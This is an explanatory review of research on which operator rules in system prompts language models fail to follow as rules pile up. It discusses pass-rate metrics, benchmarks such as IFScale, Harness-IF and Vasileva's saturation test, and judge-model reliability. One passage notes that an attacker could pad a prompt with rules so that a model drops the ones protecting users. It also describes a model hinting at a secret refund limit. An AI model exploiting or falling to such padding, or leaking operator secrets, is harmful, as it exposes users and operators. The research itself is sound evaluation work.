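# Which operator rules language models drop first, and why

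## What does it mean for a model to drop a rule first?

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Companies build these models into help desks, coding tools and shopping assistants, and usually steer them with a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that sets rules for every reply. *Claude's Constitution*, in which the AI developer Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, calls the companies and individuals who build on Anthropic's models "operators" and the people who type into the finished product "users". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses "developers" instead of "operators".

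System prompts tend to grow as operators add rules after complaints and legal reviews, and after some years nobody has read the whole list. Models break more rules as the list gets longer, but they break some more often than others. To work out which rules an operator should worry about, we need to define what it means to "drop" a rule.

### An example prompt

Larkway Air, an invented airline, runs its customer chat on a language model. The system prompt describes the airline and then gives eight rules:

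1. Use a calm, friendly tone.
2. Answer in the language the customer writes in.
3. Keep every reply to 80 words or fewer.
4. Write in plain paragraphs, without bullet points or headings.
5. Do not discuss the weather, even if the customer asks.
6. Never use the word "unfortunately".
7. If the customer mentions a medical condition, give the number of the assistance desk, 555 0142.
8. End every reply with the sentence "Thank you for flying with Larkway."

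Rule 5 looks odd out of context. It is based on an Anthropic example in which an airline forbids discussion of current weather. A new employee would probably guess the reason, which is that customers might take a remark about storms as authoritative information about flight delays.

Each line is a rule, meaning one requirement that a tester can check by itself. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who study how reliably models obey system prompts, use a narrower definition. Their "guardrails" are specifications that can be objectively judged as pass or fail, so an instruction to respond only in English counts, but a general instruction to be humorous does not. By that standard, Larkway's rule on tone may not count, but the other seven probably do.

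The eight rules differ in where and when they apply. The word limit and the ban on bullet points apply to the whole reply, the closing sentence concerns one place in it, and the rule about medical conditions applies only when a customer mentions one. The rules also differ in how they relate to the model's default behaviour, which Anthropic defines as how the model behaves "absent other instructions". Most models would answer a Spanish question in Spanish without rule 2. Rule 4 is an against-default rule for a model that habitually sets out rebooking options as a bulleted list, because the model must depart from its habit to obey it, but not for a model that writes in paragraphs anyway.

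### Three pass rates

Suppose a tester at Larkway collects 100 replies, all to messages where the customer mentions a medical condition and asks about the weather, so that every rule applies. Eight rules and 100 replies make 800 checks. If 760 pass, the per-rule pass rate is 95%. The tester can also compute this rate for a single rule, over that rule's 100 checks. The joint pass rate is the share of replies that obey all eight rules.

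In symbols, let sᵢⱼ be 1 if reply i obeys rule j and 0 if it does not. For m replies and k rules:

per-rule pass rate = (1/mk) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

joint pass rate = (1/m) · Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The product in the second line equals 1 only when every factor does, so a reply that breaks one rule fails as a whole. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) calls the two quantities instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, while *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) calls them the marginal and the strict rate.

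Neither rate determines the other. Larkway's 40 failures might fall in 40 different replies, for a joint pass rate of 60%, or in just five replies that break every rule, for a joint pass rate of 95%. If each check failed independently and with the same probability, the joint rate would be about 0.95⁸, or 66%. An operator who hears that a model follows 95% of its instructions therefore learns little about how many customers received a reply that followed all of them.

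A sensible score for a conditional rule counts only the replies in which its condition holds. If only two customers in a hundred mention a medical condition, and the tester counts the other 98 replies as passes, a model that never gives out the number still scores 98% on rule 7.

The third quantity is the single-rule pass rate, which is how often the model obeys a rule when the prompt contains no other. Testers need this baseline to tell whether a model breaks the word limit because the prompt contains seven other rules or because the model is bad at counting words.

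### Two meanings of "first"

In an invented example, a model obeys rule A in 98% of replies when A is the only rule and in 70% when it is one of many. For rule B, the figures are 50% and 47%. Adding the other rules therefore lowers compliance by 28 percentage points for A and 3 for B. Ranking the rules by how often the model breaks them in the full prompt would still put B first, because the model breaks B in 53% of replies and A in 30%, even though it already broke B in half of replies when B was the only rule.

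Either rule could be called the one the model drops first, because B has the lower pass rate but A has the greater load sensitivity. Load sensitivity is the fall in a rule's pass rate, measured against its single-rule pass rate, as the load on the model rises. Load covers everything the model must handle at once: the number of rules, the length of the text and the difficulty of the task. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, likewise separates constraints that are difficult in themselves from those that become fragile mainly when combined with others. For an operator, this means that shortening the prompt might fix A but will do almost nothing for B, which needs a better model or a program that checks the reply before it goes out.

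The rule a model drops first is either the one that fails most at a given load or the one that starts to fail earliest as load increases. Neither sense refers to the order of events inside a reply.

Load sensitivity can be measured as a ratio or a difference, and the choice can change the ranking. Vasileva divides the pass rate under load by the single-rule pass rate and calls the result "retention", which is 0.71 for A and 0.94 for B. Subtraction gives the same order here, but the two methods can give different orders. If one rule falls from 90% to 60% and another falls from 40% to 20%, the first loses more percentage points (30 against 20), while the second loses a larger share of its original pass rate (half against a third). Reporting only one of these figures can therefore lead researchers with the same measurements to different conclusions about which type of rule is most fragile.

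The baseline is also harder to construct than it looks. Deleting seven of Larkway's rules shortens the prompt and makes the remaining task easier, because the rules all constrain the same few sentences. The closing line alone takes up six of the 80 words. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, raises this objection to most of the field's work. When rules apply to the same text and differ in difficulty, adding rules also changes the task, so a fall in the pass rate does not show how much of the failure is due to the model. Outright contradictions are the extreme case. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the widely used IFEval test, warns that rules combined at random may conflict, and Harada and colleagues mapped the potential conflicts among their rules so that they could combine only compatible ones. This screening removes impossible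 prompts but leaves those in which many compatible rules constrain the same few sentences.

### What a failed check leaves open

If Rule 4 forbids bullet points and a reply contains three, the check records a zero, but at least three things may have happened. The model may have written as though the rule were absent, which is omission. It may have complied in part, writing two paragraphs before lapsing into a list. Or it may have given in to a customer's request for a list. Mu and colleagues distinguish the first case, in which a model overlooks a relevant guardrail, from the last, in which it fails to resolve conflicting demands from the system and the user.

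A model that drops an operator's rule is sometimes behaving as its developer intended. Anthropic generally ranks operators above users, but it says that the ranking is not strict and that users have some entitlements operators cannot override. Its models are meant to break an operator's rule when following it would violate one of those entitlements.

To tell which of the three occurred, a tester needs more than pass-or-fail verdicts. Testing the same rule with and without a contrary request from the customer shows whether the model gave way. To measure partial compliance, Vasileva's programs return a score between 0 and 1 alongside the verdict, so a reply of 48 words against a target of exactly 50 scores about 0.96 but still fails. She takes a wide gap between score and pass rate as a sign that the model interpreted the rule correctly but could not follow it through the whole reply. That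 inference is less certain than the score itself, because a model whose replies run to 84 words with no limit in the prompt will come very close to Larkway's limit of 80 even if the limit has no effect on them.

The same problem affects passes. If the model answers Spanish customers in Spanish regardless of its instructions, rule 2 passes in every reply, even when the rule had no effect. The remedy is to measure how often replies satisfy the rule when the prompt omits it. Otherwise, rules that match the model's default behaviour seem less likely to be dropped than they are.

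### Five explanations

Why should added load hurt some rules more than others? Five answers recur in the literature.

*Limited attention.* Most current language models are transformers, networks with components called attention heads that draw on the earlier text each time the model produces a token (a word or piece of a word). Each head gives the earlier tokens shares called attention weights, which sum to one. A longer text divides that total among more tokens, so the share for any one rule may shrink until the rule no longer affects the output.

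Rules can interfere with each other because they act on the same reply, so obeying one can make another harder to obey. Including the assistance number and the closing line, for example, leaves fewer words for the answer, which makes the word limit harder to keep. On this account, whether a model drops a rule depends on the other rules it has to follow.

*Conflict with default behaviour.* After a model has learned to predict text, its developer uses examples and rewards to train it to act as an assistant. This stage, called post-training, gives the model habits. A rule that opposes a habit has to override it in every reply, and under load the model may fall back on the habit.

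A model may drop a rule first because the rule is weakly worded. The rule may not stand out because it sits in the middle of a long paragraph without emphasis or repetition. Or it may not be specific enough. For example, "friendly" leaves more open about what the model must write than "80 words or fewer" does. Such a rule has only a weak effect on the output even at low load, and it stops having an effect sooner as load increases.

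*Training on short prompts.* If the post-training examples contained two or three rules each, the model has had little practice with twenty, and its failures would reflect that lack of practice more than any fixed limit. This is hard for outsiders to test directly because, as Mu and colleagues point out, few developers have published details of their training data.

Each account makes a different bet about Larkway's prompt.

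| Explanation | Which rule should fail first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | The rule whose share of attention shrinks most as text accumulates, whatever it requires | The rule fails while its share holds steady, or irrelevant padding that cuts its share leaves its pass rate unchanged |
| Interference between rules | A rule that competes with others for the same part of the reply, such as the word limit (3) | The rule fails equally often whichever other rules accompany it |
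| Conflict with default behaviour | An against-default rule, such as the ban on bullet points (4) for a model fond of lists | Rules for and against the default, matched on single-rule pass rate, lose equally under load |
| Weak wording | A vague or buried rule, such as the one on tone (1) | Sharper or more prominent wording of the same requirement does not make it last longer |
| Training on short prompts | Rules of any type once the prompt outgrows those in training, and rarely practised types soonest | Further training on long rule lists helps no more than the same amount of training on short ones |

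More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In a long chat, the model may pay less attention to the ban on bullet points and so return to its habit of making lists, and a model with more training on long prompts might have coped. One explanation may also underlie another, since a shortage of suitable training could be why a model distributes its attention badly. This makes crude experiments hard to interpret. If Larkway moves rule 4 to the end of the prompt and compliance improves, the result fits two rows of the table, because the move brought the rule closer to the reply and also made it more prominent.

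### Programs and judges

All of these comparisons depend on judging whether a reply obeyed a rule. One method is to use a program that counts the words, searches for "unfortunately", and compares the last sentence with the required one. IFEval uses rules that can be checked this way, and so do most of the tightly controlled experiments since then. A program always gives the same result for the same reply, and the quality of the prose doesn't affect its judgment.

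A program that checks replies can still be wrong. If it looks for an exact closing sentence, it may reject a reply that puts the sentence in bold. According to Kutomanov, IFEval found this kind of error in its own checks and added a second, looser standard. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a reply with a chatty opening line before correctly formatted data, which fails the strict check but passes the loose one. An operator whose software has to read that data will care about the strict result.

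The larger problem is that a program cannot check some rules at all. At Larkway, it can check the word limit, the bullet points, the forbidden word and the closing line. With a language detector or some labelling of the customers' messages, it can also check rules 2 and 7. It cannot check tone, and it mostly cannot check whether a reply discusses the weather, because a model can discuss a storm without using any word on a list. For such rules, researchers use a judge model, a second language model that reads the rule and the reply and decides whether the reply follows the rule.

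Judge models are more flexible than programs but less trustworthy. On ManyIFEval, a test by Harada and colleagues with up to ten program-checkable rules per prompt, a judge model found that 65.7% of responses followed all ten rules, while the programs found 21.3%. Vasileva argues that the method is circular because the judge has to keep track of many rules at once, which is the ability being tested. Judges can also favour their own answers, as GPT-4o and Gemini both did in an experiment cited in Kutomanov's review. Asking judges narrower questions helps. Mu and colleagues wrote a separate judging prompt for each system prompt, with the relevant guardrails marked by hand, and their judge agreed with their own labels in 94% of 134 responses. But some disagreement comes from the rules themselves. Kutomanov notes that human experts agreed with one another only 85% of the time on FollowBench,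 a test that includes rules of style and content.

Some recent tests combine the methods. In *VCIFBench*, a judge model extracts the word limit from the instruction and a program counts the words. *LIFT* (2026) mixes judged and program-verified rules in the same prompts. Combining the methods covers more types of rule but makes it harder to rank them. If models appear to follow tone rules better than length rules under load, the reason may be that a lenient judge scored tone and a strict program scored length. Vague wording makes this worse, because it gives the judge as much latitude as it gives the model. Experiments that use only programs avoid the problem, but they mainly test rules that a program can check by counting or matching, and many of the rules an operator would least like to see broken can't be checked that way.

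## Which kinds of rule fail first as rules accumulate?

Vasileva built a test called Constraint Saturation Evaluation to measure how compliance with different kinds of rule changes as the number of rules grows. It covers 36 types of rule, 15 models and lists of one to 12 rules.

### Sentence counts fall while forbidden words hold

Each of Vasileva's prompts is a request for a short text on a given topic, followed by a list of rules. In one example, an essay on renewable energy must have exactly three paragraphs, avoid the letter "e", use only words of up to eight characters and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs check whether the text follows each rule.

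For each prompt, a generator picks rules at random, rejects combinations whose rules contradict each other and shuffles the order. It draws details such as word counts and forbidden letters from the same ranges for every list length, so long lists do not contain harder versions of the same rules. Their selection of rules is narrower, though, because the generator rejects about 98% of random twelve-rule combinations as impossible to satisfy.

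The 36 rule types fall into eight groups. Structural rules fix the size and shape of the text, such as an exact number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Lexical rules mostly concern which letters and words appear in it. For each group, Vasileva fits a straight line to retention (the share of the single-rule pass rate that survives) against the number of rules in the list. With each added rule, structural rules lose about 7.3% of their single-rule pass rate and lexical rules about 3.6%. The ratio is about 2, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.3.

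Individual rules differ more than the groups do, as seven rows from Vasileva's results show:

| Rule | Single-rule pass rate (%) | Pass rate over all list lengths (%) | Partial-credit score minus pass rate (points) | Slope per added rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of sentences | 100 | 54 | 20 | −0.060 |
| Exact number of bullet points | 99 | 67 | 3 | −0.045 |
| Include certain words | 98 | 80 | 2 | −0.032 |
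| Use no digits | 99 | 83 | 16 | −0.035 |
| Avoid one word | 98 | 90 | 10 | −0.011 |
| Never repeat a word | 47 | 28 | 50 | −0.085 |
| Avoid one letter (lipogram) | 47 | 51 | 49 | −0.052 |

The second column averages over short and long lists, so it understates how far compliance falls when the prompt contains 12 rules. Vasileva once quotes figures from that column as single-rule rates, but her other results only work if the first column holds those rates. For example, when the prompt contains eight or more rules, responses follow the forbidden-word rule 87.4% of the time. Dividing that by the 98% in the first column gives the 89% retention she reports.

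The lipogram's slope is inconsistent with the other figures in its row. A drop of 0.052 per rule would leave about 64% of the original performance at eight rules, but Vasileva reports that the lipogram keeps 95% at eight or more. An appendix also describes its slope as shallower than −0.02. The two slopes may come from different ways of averaging over models. The retention figure is safer to use because it follows directly from the pass rates.

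The sentence count and the lipogram also show why the two meanings of "first" matter. Across all list lengths, models pass them about equally often (54% and 51%). But models always obey the sentence count when it is the only rule, and much less often when other rules are added. They fail the lipogram about half the time with or without other rules.

A rule's group is only a rough guide to how well it holds up. The lexical group includes a rule that every sentence must begin with a given letter, which drops from 93% compliance alone to 48% overall, and a rule that the first letters of the sentences must spell out an acrostic, which drops from 99% to 50%. Both depend on where sentences start, and both decline about as steeply as the sentence-count rule. The lexical rules that hold up best mostly concern single words.

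Errors in the checking programs could also explain some of the structural decline. Vasileva found that her sentence splitter had counted table rows, bullet points and data blocks as sentences, and she repaired the affected checks before the final analysis. She lists repairs to the checks on sentence order and palindromic sentence lengths, but not to the plain sentence count. Any error left there would look like load sensitivity because it would grow with the number of rules, since tables and data blocks usually appear only when another rule asks for them. Such an error probably couldn't produce the whole difference, because rules on word counts and vocabulary decline too, but the possibility makes the exact ratio of 2 less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

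### Does continuous tracking explain the order?

Vasileva proposes a deeper cause than the group a rule belongs to. She concludes that load weakens compliance with rules that need continuous tracking, but not with those the model can settle in a single decision. She bases this on the gap between a rule's partial-credit score and its pass rate, which she calls the "comprehension-maintenance gap" because she takes it to show that the model understands the rule but doesn't follow through. The gap correlates with the slope at −0.584, so rules with wider gaps tend to decline faster.

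The correlation between the gap and the slope is real but hard to interpret. Its confidence interval is wide, from −0.767 to −0.302, and a rule's difficulty on its own correlates with the slope almost as strongly, at 0.566. These data therefore cannot show that the gap is the better predictor.

The gap also partly reflects the decline it is meant to predict. Vasileva computes it from pass rates over all list lengths, so a rule that often fails in long lists has a lower pass rate and, unless its partial credit falls equally far, a wider gap. A cleaner test would measure the gap with one rule in the prompt and check whether it predicts the decline when more rules are added.

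Partial credit also depends on how each rule is scored. On a set of deliberately impossible prompts, replies scored 98.4% on the lipogram, which bans a letter, but passed only 32.9% of the time. If the score reflects the share of letters that break the ban, as these figures suggest, an essay written with no ban would also score above 90%, because most letters make up only a few percent of English text. The program that checks for a required JSON object (a standard data format) gives almost no partial credit, so the score and the pass rate differ by only 0.2 points, however well the model understood the rule.

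The lipogram is the hardest rule for the tracking account to explain. A model has to avoid a banned letter in every word, and the rule's gap is among the widest in the test, yet its pass rate barely changes as rules accumulate. In the same passage, Vasileva lists it both among the rules that decline fastest and among the three that load barely affects.

Vasileva explains the forbidden-letter rule's immunity to extra rules by looking at where replies break it. Of 5,267 failures, 4,022 were genuine attempts that contained the letter. Most of the others were refusals, or remarks that used the letter while restating the rule. Among the genuine attempts, 70.6% of violations came in the first fifth of the reply. She concludes that models use the letter almost immediately or not at all, so extra rules have no gradual loss of control to speed up.

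A calculation supports her. Slips appear early partly because only the first one in each reply is recorded, and a model that ignored the ban would break it within a few words. But if every word in every reply carried the same risk, each fifth of a reply would need about a 30% chance of containing no slip for 71% of first slips to fall in the opening fifth. Only roughly 0.2% of replies (0.3⁵) would then pass, whereas about half do. The replies must therefore be a mixture of some in which the model never controls its use of the letter and others in which it does so to the end.

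Much of that division is between models. On almost the same set of prompts, Llama 3.1 405B failed the lipogram 511 times and GPT-5.5 failed it 58 times. Models that nearly always fail cannot get much worse, which keeps the average flat. The capable models could have gotten much worse, and that would have lowered the average unless the weaker models improved. Some improvement is possible, because other rules may shorten the reply and leave fewer words that could contain the banned letter.

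Vasileva is probably right about how the lipogram fails, but this weakens her broader explanation, because a model that gets past the opening sentences usually avoids the letter for the rest of the reply while also keeping several other rules. Needing continuous attention does not seem to be enough to make a rule fragile.

Rules that depend on everything the model has already written tend to fail before rules that depend only on the next word, and this narrower distinction fits more of the table. To avoid a letter, a word or a digit, the model only has to check the word it is about to write. To produce exactly six sentences or never repeat a word, it has to keep track of the whole reply so far. Including "solar" is also easier, because once the word appears, nothing later can undo it, while a sentence count can go wrong until the reply ends. The exception is a ban on repeating any two-word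 sequence, which also depends on the whole text but keeps 86% of its single-rule performance at eight or more rules, perhaps because ordinary short texts repeat few pairs of words. This distinction is an interpretation of the ranking, and nobody has yet tested it by varying only how much of the earlier text a rule depends on.

### Bans that pass by accident

Models are especially likely to satisfy a prohibition even without being given it. Vasileva's pass rates include these accidental successes, so "Avoid one word" may look more durable than it is. Larkway's ban on "unfortunately" would be a harder test because the word is common in customer service.

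Refusals add to the problem because they fail rules that require a table or an exact number of sentences, but pass a ban on digits or a particular word unless they contain the banned item. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed. If models refuse more often as lists grow, they will appear to keep following prohibitions in replies that did not do the task.

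This cannot be the whole explanation. Grok 4.1 refused less than 1% of the prompts it failed, and Vasileva attributes almost all of its remaining 34% pass rate at 12 rules to a small set of durable rules that includes the forbidden word. The lipogram is further evidence of this. Its forbidden letters were mostly fairly common, and almost any paragraph written without the ban would contain them, so when a model passes that rule in a full reply, the rule has almost certainly changed what it wrote.

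Vasileva also tested which rule models break when two rules conflict. When a prompt banned a letter and required words containing it, models included the required words in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the letter ban in at most 7%. When a prompt banned digits and also required numbers written in digits, they obeyed the ban in 84% to 91% of cases and almost never supplied the numbers. Vasileva summarises the second result as prohibitions taking priority over requirements, but in the first test models usually followed the requirement.

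Default behaviour could explain both. Ordinary writing contains common letters and can easily do without digits, so in each case the surviving rule is the one that requires less departure from ordinary writing. Models also followed a rule to alternate short and long sentences more often than they followed a rule to make each sentence longer than the last, and Vasileva notes that alternating lengths are closer to natural prose. However, each pairing appeared with only three topics, and the rules models drop when forced to choose may not be the ones they drop first as rules accumulate. In one pairing, models gave up the lipogram to complete a ranking puzzle, even though the lipogram lasts longer than the puzzle when rules merely accumulate.

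### Adding a task instead of more rules

Load can also come from the customer's task. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, borrowed the concept of prospective memory from psychology, where it means remembering to carry out an intention later. The main experiment used 15 rule types from IFEval, with six prompts for each. Every prompt contained a task and a formatting rule, such as writing an essay entirely in capitals. Mittal added a second task to the end and checked whether the reply still obeyed the rule.

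The three models, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, date from 2024 and 2025. Without the second task they obeyed between 86% and 89% of the rules. Adding one school-level maths problem brought the rates down to between 79% and 84%, and adding five brought them to between 67% and 72%. The single maths problem affected the rule types very unevenly:

| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
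|---|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Reply in JSON | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Write in capitals only | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Keep to a word limit | 0 | 0 | −6 |

*Change in pass rate, in percentage points, after one maths problem was added.*

Each type of rule has six prompts, so a change of 17 points is one prompt, and the largest drops are three prompts. Mittal warns that the individual figures are only indicative and puts more weight on the pattern across types. According to the paper, rules due at the end of a reply are the most vulnerable and prohibitions are the safest.

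The results support the second half of that claim better than the first. Of the four rules whose compliance fell most, only the closing phrase has to come at the end. JSON and capitals apply to the whole reply, and bullet points can go anywhere. In another experiment, Mittal gave models up to five rules at once, including one that asked for a postscript. DeepSeek followed that rule every time and Llama 98.6% of the time, but o4-mini followed it only 77.8% of the time. Compliance was lower on average for rules that required a certain number of highlighted sections or bullet points. All three models followed both prohibitions at least 99% of the time.

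The failures themselves raise a bigger doubt about whether the models forgot anything. Mittal read 187 replies that solved the added task but broke a rule the model had obeyed without it. In 44 of them, the model wrote the required ending and then kept writing. One prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song as required and then wrote the summary. The checking program counted this as a failure, even though the model had followed the instruction to "finish the song" with that word.

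Another prompt asked for exactly three dog names as bullet points and then set a maths problem. The model gave three names and used a separate list for its calculations, so the checker counted seven bullet points. Mittal sorts the failures into five kinds. In four of them, which cover 169 of the 187 cases, the model applied a rule to one part of the reply but not to another. The model may have forgotten the rule, or it may have reasonably guessed that the rule applied only to the first task.

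The distinction matters to an operator because the two problems need different remedies. Suppose a Larkway customer asks about baggage and then about a refund, and the model puts "Thank you for flying with Larkway" after the baggage answer. Stating more clearly where the sentence belongs may be enough if the model misread the rule's scope, but it may not help if the model lost track of the rule. Rule 8 already says "every reply", which makes its scope clearer than that of many of Mittal's prompts, so the 50-point drop probably overstates the risk that the model will break this rule.

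Mittal and Vasileva agree that bans on particular words survive well, but they disagree about whether applying throughout a response helps a rule survive. Mittal argues that a ban on commas survives because every word gives the model another chance to apply it, while a closing phrase has to wait until the end. Vasileva argues that rules are more vulnerable when the model has to keep applying them. Neither explanation covers both sets of results, since the lipogram and capitals-only rules both apply throughout, yet the lipogram lasts and capitals-only fails in all three of Mittal's models.

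Length rules seem harder to follow when they require an exact word count, which only one length can satisfy. That would explain why compliance with Mittal's word limit hardly changes as rules are added, while Vasileva finds exact word counts among the hardest rules in her test. Larkway's rule of 80 words or fewer is closer to Mittal's. A model that usually writes 50 words can easily stay under that limit, but it might struggle to write exactly 80.

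### Do models fail to act more often than they overstep?

Longer jobs often involve rules about actions as well as text. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps. Each of the 60 tasks came with 25 to 35 rules. The study mainly examines rules that oppose default behaviour, but it also breaks down the failures by what each rule requires.

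Models failed rules that require an action or set a minimum slightly more often than rules that forbid something or set a maximum (23.8% of checks versus 20.8%). The first type accounted for 77.1% of the 8,440 failures and the second for 20.8%, with mild preferences making up the rest. Huang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the number of checks, since the tasks contained over three times as many of the first type as of the second.

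This is a much smaller difference than Vasileva's and Mittal's results would suggest. This may be partly because prohibitions in coding work are harder to keep than a ban on a word. To obey a ban on creating temporary files, a model has to give up a convenient way of working, while most essays avoid a given word without effort. The experiments also measure different things. Every Harness-IF task carries a long list of rules, and the published breakdown has no single-rule pass rates, so it shows which rules models break most often in a crowded prompt but not which ones they break more often because of the crowding.

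When rules are grouped by subject, output control had the lowest pass rate, at 70.9%, and was the weakest group for 11 of the 12 models. Quantitative limits had the highest, at 82.6%. Workflow rules (76.0%), code style and tool use fell between the two. The high pass rate for quantitative limits fits the distinction between limits and exact counts, since these rules set maximums and minimums.

Many operator rules also apply only under a condition, as Larkway's rule about medical conditions does. *AGENTIF* (2025), a test of how well models follow instructions when they work as agents, classifies each rule by whether it concerns formatting, meaning or tool use, and separately by how it is expressed, including whether a condition triggers it. The classification draws on a study of about 100 real-world instructions. Separating the two is useful because the same requirement can be written with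 or without a condition. "Give the assistance number" and "give the assistance number if the customer mentions a medical condition" call for the same text, but the second also requires the model to notice whether the customer has mentioned a medical condition.

Conditional rules showed no sign of failing sooner because of that extra step in Harness-IF, where models obeyed 79.7% of them, compared with 76.0% of plain commands and prohibitions. The comparison counts only cases in which the judge decided that the condition had arisen. If the judge and the model both overlook a condition, the failure isn't counted, which makes the reported rate for conditional rules too high.

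Reliance on a judge model is a serious weakness in all of these comparisons. A judge took part in 86.8% of Harness-IF's verdicts. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts, which is little better than chance given the overall pass rates. Rules scored by the judge alone passed 72.6% of the time, while those checked by searching for a text pattern passed 86.1%. The scoring method also varies with the type of rule, so some types may look harder because a judge scored more of their rules. Differences of three or four points between types are therefore too small to rely on. The 12-point gap between output control and quantitative limits is more substantial, but the same problem could affect it.

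### Tone, scope, escalation and confidentiality

Operators often care most about rules that these experiments barely test. Vasileva rejected a rule to maintain a formal tone because no program could check it, and also rejected a rule that the reply must be factually accurate. Mittal's 15 rule types come from IFEval and are also ones a program can check. Rules on professional writing make up 28% of the 642 entries in Harness-IF's library, but none of them count toward the scores on the coding tasks. They appear only in a separate set of 40 non-coding cases with a different scoring method.

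Some indirect evidence on tone comes from InFoBench, an earlier test that Vasileva cites. Models did best on content and style, less well on format, and worst on numbers and linguistic form. But InFoBench did not add rules step by step, so it cannot show whether models keep a friendly tone longer than they keep to a word limit.

Scope rules limit what the model may discuss. Larkway's ban on discussing the weather is harder to follow than a forbidden-word rule, which is among the kinds least likely to fail. A model can avoid the word "storm" by checking one word at a time, but to avoid the subject it has to recognise that a remark about conditions at the destination airport counts as weather, even when the customer has asked about it directly. In Mittal's and Vasileva's prompts, no customer asks for what the operator has forbidden.

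Escalation rules tell the model to pass a conversation to a human when a condition is met, such as a customer threatening legal action. The condition may not arise until many messages into the conversation. The closest evidence comes from Harness-IF's results on conditional rules, but those rules come from coding work and the results depend on the unreliable judge. An operator could test escalation rules more directly by writing conversations in which the condition clearly arises and running each one twice, once with the escalation rule alone and once with the full system prompt.

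Relying on results from the wrong type of rule could do the most damage with confidentiality rules. If Larkway tells the model never to reveal the largest refund it can offer, a program can search the replies for the exact amount. A model may pass that check nearly every time but could still tell a customer that a request for £300 is "just over what I can approve". Vasileva warns that an attacker might fill a prompt with extra rules so that the model drops the ones that protect users. Her experiment makes that worth testing, but none of her 36 rule types protects a secret. Even if models keep following a rule that bans a word, that is no reason to assume they would keep following a confidentiality rule.

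## How many rules can a model hold, and are later ones lost first?

Vasileva's longest lists had 12 rules, but operators' prompts can contain dozens or hundreds. If a model can keep track of only so many rules at once, the length of the list might matter more than what any one rule requires. Such a limit is often called a capacity, which this section defines by behaviour alone, as the number of rules beyond which compliance falls below a stated level. Thin attention, interference between rules or lack of practice could each produce such a limit, so finding one doesn't identify the cause.

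If a model can hold only so many rules, it must drop some from a longer list. When the rules are equally difficult, they differ in little except their order, so the experiments that measure capacity are also the best tests of whether later rules fail first.

### Up to 500 keywords in one report

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report while following between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a particular word. The words came from annual reports that American companies file with their financial regulator, and a program searched each model's report for them. The test, called IFScale, covered 20 models from seven providers, with five random selections of words for each number of rules.

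With 500 words on the list, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68% of them, OpenAI's o3 included 62.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 52.7%. Performance declined in three patterns as the list grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, which the researchers call threshold decay. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily from the start. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout declined steeply on short lists and then levelled off, with models of this type eventually including only 7% to 15% of the words.

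The threshold at 150 words is where Gemini 2.5 Pro starts to miss rules, not the most it can follow. When given 500 words to include, it included about 340. If it could hold only 150, it would have included 150 of the 500, or 30%.

Some of the misses may also occur because models keep their reports too short to fit all the keywords, even when they haven't lost track of the list. Given 500 keywords, o3 produced reports of only about 1,500 tokens, and Jaroslawicz and colleagues estimate that every third word had to be a keyword. The scores also leave out some failures, because the program repeated a request when the model refused, returned a bare list of words or wrote a report that a judge model rated incoherent.

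When a model missed a required word, it usually omitted the word altogether. Less often, it modified the word, for example by writing "strategic" instead of "strategy". Many models made the two errors about equally often on short lists, but omissions became more common than modifications as the lists grew. On a 500-word list, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for every one it modified. The counting method somewhat exaggerates this difference, because a variant counts as a modification only if it matches at least the first 80% of the required word. "Accountable" in place of "accountability" would count as an omission, even though the researchers use that pair to illustrate a modification. Keyword rules also offer few ways to comply in part, so a model that omits keywords when the list is long might still partly follow a rule on tone or length.

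### Why perfect replies disappear by 80 rules

IFScale's models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced the leading ones. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested some newer models by having them write a short essay under lists of 10 to 160 rules. Every list included the same five rules: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. Programs checked every rule, and the main score was the joint pass rate.

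| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

*Essays that obeyed every rule, in per cent.*

At 80 rules, the only perfect essays were three of Gemini's 160 and one of Qwen 27B's 160, so Eliav's abstract is nearly right in giving the rate as zero for every model. At 120 rules, no essays were perfect.

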